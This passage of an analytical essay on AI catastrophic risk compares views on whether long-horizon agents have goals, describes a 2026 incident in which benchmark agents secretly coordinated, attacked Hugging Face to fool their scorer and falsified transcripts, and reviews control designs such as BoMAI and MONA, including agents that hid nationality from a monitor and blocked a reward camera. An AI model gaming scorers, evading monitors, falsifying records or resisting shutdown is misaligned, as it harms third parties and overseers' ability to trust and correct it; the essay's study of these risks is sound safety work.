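Their measure can't establish this alone, because it describes results, not aims. Suppose a third robot aims for 17 metres instead of 20 but steers badly, stopping at 12 metres half the time and at 22 the other half. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 25, so its incoherence is about 0.74. By this measure it is mostly a hot mess, yet its aim is as wrong and as stable as that of the robot that always stops at 17. Better steering would reduce the variance but leave the aim wrong.

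Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objective matched the intended one. They point out that if an objective is badly specified, the consistent error it causes could come to dominate as models become more capable. They therefore see their results as a reason to work harder on reward hacking and misspecified goals. Recommenders rewarded for clicks and chatbots rewarded for approval have badly specified objectives of this kind.

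### Does success at long tasks require wanting something?

Nate Soares takes nearly the opposite view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition makes no claim about feelings or internal workings. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, and an agent that switched to a new target after each one would rarely finish. He therefore thinks that being good at long tasks is more or less the same as wanting things.

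He adds that the agent might not pursue the goals its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but it gave them desires for food, warmth and admiration, and they later invented birth control. An agent trained on long tasks might similarly pursue a mix of things that were correlated with success in training. If people then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as an obstacle to those goals.

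The hot mess study doesn't contradict this as directly as it seems to, because it examined errors and Soares is writing about success. The two accounts even agree about what a long task requires. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with variance s². After 100 uncorrected steps, the variance is 100s². If the agent removes a fifth of its current deviation at every step, the variance never exceeds

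s² / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8s².

An agent that completes very long tasks must be making corrections, and it has to correct towards some target. Soares uses "want" to mean this target. METR's estimates of task time horizons have risen a great deal since Sonnet 4 and o4-mini came out, so newer models evidently correct themselves better over long tasks.

The target need not be fixed or hidden. Paul, a commenter on the essay, objects that a language model asked to achieve X will suggest ways round each obstacle, and so "wants" X by this definition, but a new prompt will make it want something else. Arguments about catastrophe depend on people being unable to control what the AI wants, and he thinks the essay moves from the first meaning of "want" to the second. He still expects more capable systems to be more likely to want reward, or something that usually accompanies it, but he doesn't think long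 tasks are the main reason.

Another commenter imagines an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how helpful it seems. Such a system might finish the project while aiming only for the next good rating, so its planning horizon could be far shorter than the task.

Some evidence suggests that large models have preferences that persist across prompts. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking. Larger models' answers fitted better, and circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rare in the largest models.

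Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young class this work as another questionnaire, and their objections apply to it. A model could give perfectly consistent answers about which outcome is better and never act to bring it about. It could also hold those preferences and act on them erratically, so consistent answers are compatible with the hot mess results. Researchers still need to show that the preferences a model states are the ones that guide its actions over a long task.

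### Why did agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Without being told to, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

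For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's early account, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), instead described an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark.

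METR's explanation fits the circumstances better. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any of them. Finding it took them less than four hours, according to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They had little need to steal answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

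The most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. METR had a language model read their transcripts and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
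| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

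METR is cautious about these labels, which it had no time to check in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the labels and was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not run, so they could not test their explanation, for instance by telling new agents how the scorer worked and seeing whether they still attacked.

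Written reasoning may also misrepresent what caused an action. But these agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning and seemed to assume the scorer would not read it, so they probably didn't write it to look good.

The evidence therefore supports the immediate motive fairly well, but not the aim behind it. An agent might have joined the attack because it wanted a passing score, because it wanted to finish whatever task it had, or because it had learned to go along with other agents. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest, which is odd for an agent that wants only a passing score, although many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

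METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for investigators of serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how those had arisen from training.

The attack resembles Soares's description more than it resembles a hot mess. The agents worked for days towards much the same goal and found ways round one obstacle after another, though the main obstacle was imaginary. They knew they were in an evaluation, but this did not make them behave better. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and a few raised ethical objections, but hardly any stopped. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

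The incident also complicates the testing dilemma. ExploitGym was supposed to be a contained test, but it harmed a real company even though the agents seem to have had no interest in escaping human control. At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results. These attempts were obvious and small-scale, and the agents always said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But anyone who judges an agent by its transcript needs to be sure the agent has not tampered with it.

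### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these problems by examining a model's internal computations. A method that could read an aim directly from those computations would work even if the agent lied or recognised that it was being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand models well enough to evaluate their safety rigorously this way.

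Researchers can already find some things inside a model that bear on its aims. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models before and after the kind of training that Betley's team used. They found a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in text, that predicted whether a model would misbehave broadly. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it improved the model's behavior. A developer could watch for such a pattern during training, but it indicates only a general disposition to behave badly, not what the model would try to bring about.

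Anthropic's researchers used a related method to study evaluation awareness. When they suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to represent being in a test, its misbehaviour increased in some cases. Developers may therefore be able to make a model less suspicious without building a more convincing test. This only partly resolves the testing dilemma, because they can't be sure they have found every way the model represents its suspicion.

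*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether people can discover a model's aims. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in how another model scored its answers, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

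Access to the model evidently helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, where the hidden objective had left traces. They knew there was something to find, and Marks's team could tell them whether they had found it. Nobody could give that confirmation for an aim that emerged by accident. Such an aim might also not exist as a separate component, since an agent could work out what to pursue from its world model as each situation arose. A team that searched such an agent and found nothing would not know whether the agent was safe or the search had missed something.

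## Is this a distinct class of catastrophic risk?

Many technologies are hard to inspect, and many AI systems influence people, so long-horizon planners that model people are a distinct class of risk only if something else sets them apart. They might have a cause of harm that other systems lack, or fail in a way that ordinary testing misses. The class might also have a boundary clear enough for an engineer to look at a real system and tell whether it belongs. A class can meet one of these standards without the others. Influenza, for example, has its own cause, but doctors often can't tell it from other infections by looking at the patient.

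Long-horizon planners seem to have a distinct cause of harm. But some other systems are also hard to test, and nobody has yet defined the class in a way that makes clear which of today's language models belong to it.

### A danger that resists correction

A planner with the wrong aim might resist being switched off, because it could not carry out its plan afterwards. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, does not try to prevent the cleanup. He accepts that AI systems without a motive to resist could still do a great deal of damage. But they would have only the power people had already given them and would not fight to keep it, so he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time.

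Both the long horizon and the human model contribute to this danger. Carlsmith's definition centers on awareness of power rather than a long horizon, but he calls agents that plan strategically for the long term the "most paradigmatically dangerous" kind. Such agents have more time to acquire power, and they can justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until deployment. They are also more likely to hold on to power, whereas a myopic agent might give it up once it finished its task. A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, because an extremely capable system might do enormous harm in an afternoon.

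AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans without modeling people. Its model of the world covers only the board, so it can't consider what would happen if someone unplugged it. A more powerful planner that understood machines and raw materials but not people could still use up something that people need. But it would not foresee their objections, so it would have no reason to hide what it was doing.

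Cohen's long-term planning agents (LTPAs) resemble Carlsmith's dangerous systems more than the two definitions suggest. Cohen and colleagues would forbid only LTPAs capable of thwarting human control, and an agent could hardly thwart that control without understanding the people who exercise it.

### Four other routes to disaster

People could use a persuasive AI for their own ends. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. The AI then doesn't need to plan over a long horizon, because the person supplies the plan. The persuaders in Hackenburg's trials argued for whatever position the researchers gave them. They needed little information about the individual listener, but relied on general patterns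 in what convinces people. Unlike an independent planner, such a scheme depends on people, who can be arrested, bribed or talked out of it.

Systems that pursue engagement don't need a long horizon to influence users. Carroll's myopic recommender shifted its simulated users' preferences, though less than the long-horizon one did. Such systems don't need an explicit human model either, since trial and error on enough users can have the same effect. It is harder to see how such a system alone could cause an existential catastrophe. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of releasing it, and the model did nothing to prevent this. Resistance to a withdrawal would more probably come from the company that profits or from users. Bengio and colleagues mention that people who grow attached to AI systems may want to remove the restrictions on those systems.

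#### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears and people lose much of their influence.

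States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI profits and protected by automated police to have even less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture would also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but it could survive if AI systems were enough to keep it going.

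Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, this can move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Firms and countries that hold back on AI would also lose ground to those that don't.

The argument relies on AI replacing human labour almost completely, because people would keep some bargaining power if any essential work still required them. It doesn't rely on planning, since the drift can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asked and no person or machine intends the result. The cultural part of the argument, which includes AI companions and content designed to exploit psychological weaknesses, would be weaker if AI systems couldn't model human responses, but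 the economic pressure would be much the same.

#### Many agents, none of which looks far ahead

A group of short-sighted agents can fail together without a plan. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. None of these programs has to predict anything about people.

A group can also do what no member could do alone. Carlsmith allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting systems that don't plan. To see how, suppose that a supervising program pays each worker program

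r + γV,

where r is the immediate reward for an action, V is the supervisor's estimate of how well things will go afterwards, and γ is a discount factor. Action A earns 1 now and leads to a situation that the supervisor values at 5. Action B earns nothing now but leads to one valued at 10. A myopic worker paid only r chooses A. With γ = 0.9, the payment is 5.5 for A and 9 for B, so the same worker chooses B, although it still looks no further than its next payment. If the supervisor's estimates are accurate, the worker behaves exactly like a planner with a discount factor of 0.9.

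The horizon therefore has to be judged for the whole arrangement. An inspector who examined each worker separately would find only myopic agents.

Some researchers hope to control powerful agents with a chain of overseers, each only slightly weaker than the agent it supervises. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that if all of them are reinforcement learners, the strongest could seize the reward system and give every overseer the maximum reward. This would take little coordination, because the overseers would only have to do nothing. He would worry much less about a chain of AI systems that imitated people, because it would amount to an organisation of humans. Although his scenario involves many agents, it still needs one at the top that aims to secure reward for a long time, so it belongs with the long-horizon planners.

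The attack on Hugging Face falls between these cases. The agents pursued much the same goal for days, but their messages showed no plan that extended beyond the evaluation.

| Route | What remains without a long horizon | What remains without a human model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planner that models people | Sudden harm, with little reason to prepare or wait | Competition for resources, with no way to foresee resistance |
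| People using persuasive AI | Nearly everything, because people supply the plan | Very little, because the AI no longer knows what convinces anyone |
| Systems that pursue engagement | Nearly everything | Much of it, because trial and error can replace the model |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Nearly everything, because competition drives it | The economic and political parts |
| Many short-sighted agents | Accidental chain reactions | The same chain reactions |

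Only the planner depends heavily on both. This supports treating the combination as a separate cause of catastrophic risk, but not as the only serious one, since most of the risks in the table would remain even if every long-horizon planner were banned.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes two hypotheses. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt event caused by a superintelligent system destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse. The hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts (one system or many), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors) and how it develops (in one accelerating process or through separate harms that reinforce one another).

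Her illustration is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

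Manipulation is only one contributor to this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from a shock like this, and that each of five pressures, including manipulation, doubles that chance. One pressure alone raises it to 2%, which might not alarm anyone, but all five together raise it to 32%. Removing manipulation would then halve the risk to 16%, which is still sixteen times the original level.

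The scenario's weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most of those economies recovered. The other accounts explain permanence better. A planner might prevent recovery, and in Kulveit's account people lose the bargaining power they would need to reverse the process.

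A long-horizon planner could contribute to either kind of catastrophe. It could seize control suddenly, or it could spend years making people more dependent and less trusting, adding to a collapse that began elsewhere. A decisive catastrophe might also involve little manipulation, as when a system overwhelms people by force. Kasirzadeh suggests that decisive catastrophes are often associated with long-horizon planners partly because debate about them has historically centred on reinforcement learning and on agents acting in an environment. Work on social harms has covered a wider range of AI.

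### Is it uniquely hard to test?

Testing is central to Cohen and his co-authors' case for a separate category. In the one-line abstract of their *Science* article, they ask governments to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". Cohen's complaint that nobody knows how to make LTPAs safe is partly about the current state of the science, so a better theory could remove some agents from the category even if the agents themselves didn't change.

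Ordinary tests also miss several other routes to catastrophe, as they missed GPT-4o's flattery. Even a perfect test of a single model would miss gradual disempowerment, since there might be nothing wrong with that model. Misuse is easier to examine, at least in part, because researchers can measure how persuasive a system is without knowing who will use it.

This risk differs from the others because better tests may not expose it. A test for flattery would probably have caught the problem in GPT-4o, and economists could track the share of decisions that people still make. But a capable planner may respond to a better test by behaving well until the test ends. An agent with a short horizon has much less reason to do this, because the reward for passing comes too late to affect its choices.

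A system that behaves differently when tested isn't necessarily planning far ahead. OpenAI's o3 behaved better when it suspected a test, but that could be a habit it learned in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to deceive the scorer of the evaluation they were in. Testers already face systems that react to tests, whether or not those systems are long-horizon planners.

### Planning as one capability among several

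Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the article that treats long-term planners as a separate category. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which doesn't single them out. The report is a synthesis by many people, so it need not reflect his own view. Its writing group included Kasirzadeh, Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will escape ordinary controls, and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

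Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They name three conditions for this. The systems need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Their partial list of relevant capabilities has seven entries:

- acting autonomously, which includes making and carrying out long-term plans
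- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness, such as knowing when a test is under way
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- making and maintaining copies of itself

A planner that models people would combine at least the first and third, and probably others. But experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

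In February 2026, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would allow loss of control. Most of the evidence came from laboratories. In one experiment, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or was discovered. They also judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require, because the agents lost track of long tasks and adapted badly to obstacles.

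Later events have weakened that last judgement. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete far longer tasks, though only half the time, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Neither shows the reliability that a lasting takeover would need. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues still seem right that there is too little evidence to determine whether the capabilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into a real risk of losing control.

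Their third condition also limits what any classification of agents can achieve. They ask how critical the systems around an AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same planner is far less dangerous answering customers' questions than managing a cloud computing platform, where it could start new machines and perhaps copy itself onto them. However, the team does distinguish "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much. This roughly matches the distinction between Cohen's planner and Kulveit's drift.

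### Where does a language model belong?

In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen called current language models a "kind of unholy hybrid". He said that models trained on human feedback were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitating human text. The training of one such model shows how hard the boundary is to draw.

At first the model only learns to predict text, so Cohen would exempt it as a pure imitator. It is less clear whether the model meets Carlsmith's definition, because he thinks a large text predictor could conceivably do something like planning as it writes, and that its output might not show whether it does.

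Next, developers reward the model for replies that people like. This makes it a reinforcement learner, which brings it closer to the category. But if the reward covers only a single reply, nobody has designed the model to prefer plans that work over a long time, so it does not clearly belong to it.

Developers may train a model on tasks that take hours and reward it for the finished result. Carlsmith expects reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps to produce longer horizons by default. But a model can also finish a long task while looking no further than the next step. Two models could therefore be equally good at a week's work even if only one is a long-horizon planner, and no one could tell which from their finished work.

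Developers also can't settle the question by measuring how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Cohen suggested that a model might develop superhuman abilities just to imitate people slightly more accurately, yet use them only to produce human-level output. Retraining it towards another objective might release those abilities, though he wasn't sure how easily. In that case, a small amount of reinforcement learning could turn an exempt system into a dangerous one. Cohen's description of the hybrid as a weak reinforcement learner is also becoming outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as refining models for specific tasks.

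*Position* (2025) proposes a boundary based on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. An inspector could count actions without knowing the agent's goals. But the count would include a warehouse robot that takes thousands of harmless steps, and might leave out a system that could cause harm with one well-chosen message to an official. As an interim measure, Cohen suggested combining a list of dangerous capabilities with estimates of the resources and training needed to produce them. When he tried to name a safe amount of computation, he first said ten to the power of "20 something" operations, then said it might be "30 something", which is roughly ten billion times more.

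Some cases are easy to classify. When engineers write the planner themselves, as Sadigh did, the horizon is a number in the code. AlphaGo is clearly outside the class because its model doesn't include anyone who could switch it off. A system trained only to imitate people is outside Cohen's category by definition, though Carlsmith would want to know more about it.

Almost everything else is a matter of degree, including how far ahead an agent looks, how well it understands people and how capable it is. Carlsmith writes that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. Cohen is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary either, and accepts that any rule adopted now would catch some harmless systems. The threshold that matters to him is whether an agent can escape human control, which depends partly on the world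 around it. People could make escape harder, he said, or they could "sleepwalk into a world" where systems barely more intelligent than humans can escape.

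## Which designs would remove the reason to manipulate?

An agent has a reason to manipulate someone when it cares about a later result, that result depends on what the person does, and the agent can predict how the person will react. Some researchers would remove one of these conditions by shortening the agent's horizon, ignoring its effects on people when scoring its plans, or leaving people out of its world model. Others would keep the agent's behaviour close to that of humans, or replace the agent with a system that predicts but has no goals. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would keep the planner and add fixed safety objectives to its goal.

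### Ending the episode before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes the simplest case of a shortened horizon, an agent called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who sets it tasks and rewards it. The agent tries only to maximise its reward for the current episode, which ends when the door opens. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has given out all the episode's rewards by the time he leaves. Taking over the world would therefore gain the agent nothing, even if it knew how.

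This works only if the agent understands where its reward comes from. If it came to believe that its reward was whatever the episode's log showed a year later, it would have a reason to get someone to alter the log. BoMAI reduces this danger by favouring world models that need little memory. Cohen's team assumes that an accurate model needs more memory than the true one if it makes reward depend on the agent's effects on the outside world, because it has to represent more of the world. Given that assumption, they prove that the agent almost certainly settles on a harmless model in the long run if the penalty on memory is severe enough. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes so that the agent can learn.

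The memory assumption has only modest support. The team found that programs with above-median scores on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. The proof also doesn't cover the agent's early stages, but the team expects the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

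BoMAI as described would need far too much computation to build. Even a practical version would be limited to work that the operator can judge without leaving the room, so it could propose a drug but couldn't learn from the clinical trial. It would still have a reason to manipulate the operator, since a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of deception isn't an existential danger, so people can fix it by trial and error. For instance, the operator could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal.

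They consider blackmail more serious. An agent that doesn't care about the outside world might threaten to damage it unless the operator gives it the maximum reward. They answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing once he left. That would protect the world, but the episode's work would be thrown away.

### Judging one step at a time

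Google DeepMind researchers developed a more practical way to shorten the horizon, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA adjusts it to maximise

reward now + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the step without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can still take steps that pay off only much later, provided that the overseer can see why they are promising.

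In the earlier recommender example, a provocative post lost 0.2 expected clicks immediately but made the user click more from then on. A far-sighted agent accepts that loss. A MONA agent accepts it only if the overseer's approval for the provocative post is at least 0.2 higher than for the neutral one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses Everitt's path test to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on future states, because no path runs from its present action through those states to the quantity it maximises.

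MONA's formula is nearly the same as the one that made short-sighted worker programs act like a planner when a supervisor rewarded them for the estimated value of their results. In MONA, the overseer, rather than the agent, considers long-term consequences, so the method's safety depends on where the overseer's estimates come from.

#### The experiments

Farquhar's team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. If the task was to count something in a list, for example, it could test only cases where the answer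 was zero and submit a program that always returned zero. Over ten training runs per method, the MONA agent earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team had told it to act like a bad programmer at the start, which they believe affected how it learned.

The second setting involved loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan, seeing only its own rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an identical English teacher's finances with concern.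 The monitor detected almost none of this, and the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both ordinary training and MONA. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score, which was already roughly the best possible without using nationality, hardly changed.

In the third, a small grid game, the agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could also collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box. The table combines the original team's released data for neural network agents with results from a later experiment by an independent researcher, reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

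| Training method | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath checked the first two rows against the released data but didn't retrain those agents at full scale, so this is a weak replication. His own contribution is the third row. The original experiment calculated approval from a policy already known to behave well, which nobody would have for a real task. Heath replaced it with two simple models that predicted whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The agent never cheated, but it also failed to complete the task about 88% of the time. It could barely push a box, so it had little chance to cheat. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in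 the original, and most configurations had only one run. The results leave open whether a learned overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

#### What the overseer fails to see

MONA does nothing about manipulation that pays off within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give sycophancy as an example, since the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well. This is a large exception, because the chatbots that learned to flatter or mislead simulated users mostly did it for the next rating. The team argues for MONA on the grounds that people can detect and fix one-step tricks more easily than tricks spread over many steps.

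In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) questioned whether MONA removes the longer tricks. In the programming experiment, trivial tests are as correct as thorough ones, so a score for correctness alone gives the agent no reason to avoid trivial ones. Lindner agreed and said the model scoring the tests probably also rewarded thoroughness, much as a person would find ten trivial tests odd. MONA therefore needs an overseer who rates the first step of a trick at least slightly below honest work, even without knowing what the trick is.

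Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who imagines a plan's future can be misled by foreseeing only part of it. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual corporate structure, and the overseer correctly foresees large profits but not the fraud that will produce them. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of the fraud. This problem requires partial foresight, because an overseer who foresaw nothing would have no reason to approve and one who foresaw everything would refuse. Lindner thought such partial foresight unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but accepted that it could arise with a prediction market, where some traders might foresee the profits and have no reason to mention the fraud.

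The more approval depends on actual results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. An experiment by Farquhar's team in the loan setting supports this worry. When they based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the agent made after reading the summary, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this influenced the copy.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar's team gives the example of Move 37, a move by AlphaGo that first looked like a mistake to experts and later proved brilliant. They think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because commentators seemed to find the move reasonable once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how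 far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expects a good deal of improvement to be possible, since he often recognises excellent research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

The MONA paper also proves that if approval equals the true value of continuing with an expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems, which it argues people can still monitor and correct.

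### Scoring a plan as if nobody had been influenced

MONA prevents the agent from pursuing any later reward that the overseer doesn't foresee. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a narrower cut, which lets the agent plan far ahead but gives it no credit for results that it gets by changing people. Designers first mark some part of the world as "delicate", such as a user's political beliefs. They then score each plan by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. In symbols, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

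E[U(a, Z_d)],

where U is its utility and Z_d is the state that the person would have been in under the default action d. Everything else responds to a as usual.

The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates what the short path would be worth if the person were still standing there, which is nothing, and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent does use the short path. It has no rule to keep the person where they are, only no reason to move them. (It has no reason to rescue them either.)

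The paper also tests the method on the news recommender that Krueger's team had built. Users' interests drifted more slowly than with an unmodified recommender, accuracy fell only slightly, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. But even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, so removing the incentive is enough only if the person is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but it acknowledges that stability is hard to prove.

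A second difficulty is knowing Z_d. Nobody can observe the same user both with and without the agent's influence, and according to the paper, experiments alone can't reveal the quantity it needs beyond a single step. Designers must simulate the person, assume a natural trend, or hold the person's state fixed, as in the fixed-user-model approach to recommenders. They must also list everything delicate in advance, because an agent with no incentive to change the operator's beliefs could still have an incentive to change who the operator is.

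### Leaving people out of the model

A planner that can't predict people can't choose actions for their effect on what people believe. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into designs that work without human models. One of their main arguments is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and reviewers think the plans are excellent. If the AI knew nothing about people, the reviewers' approval is independent evidence that the plans are good. But if it modelled people, it may have chosen the plans because reviewers would approve of them, which makes their approval much weaker evidence.

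Any search that uses a model of human approval will tend to find whatever the model rates highly, including options it rates highly by mistake, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The same problem weakens MONA when the agent can predict its overseer well.

One objection to leaving people out of an AI's models is that a useful assistant has to understand them, as the intern in the penicillin example did. Even a transport planner must predict where people will want to go. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge such difficulties, including that tasks that seem unrelated to people still contain information about them, as a puzzle does about its designer. Language models learn from human writing, so leaving people out would mean giving up the main method of building general-purpose AI.

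The idea is more practical for specialised tools. An AI that designs alloys or proves theorems can do valuable work without information about who will use the results. But lacking information about people would make it worse at avoiding accidental harm to them.

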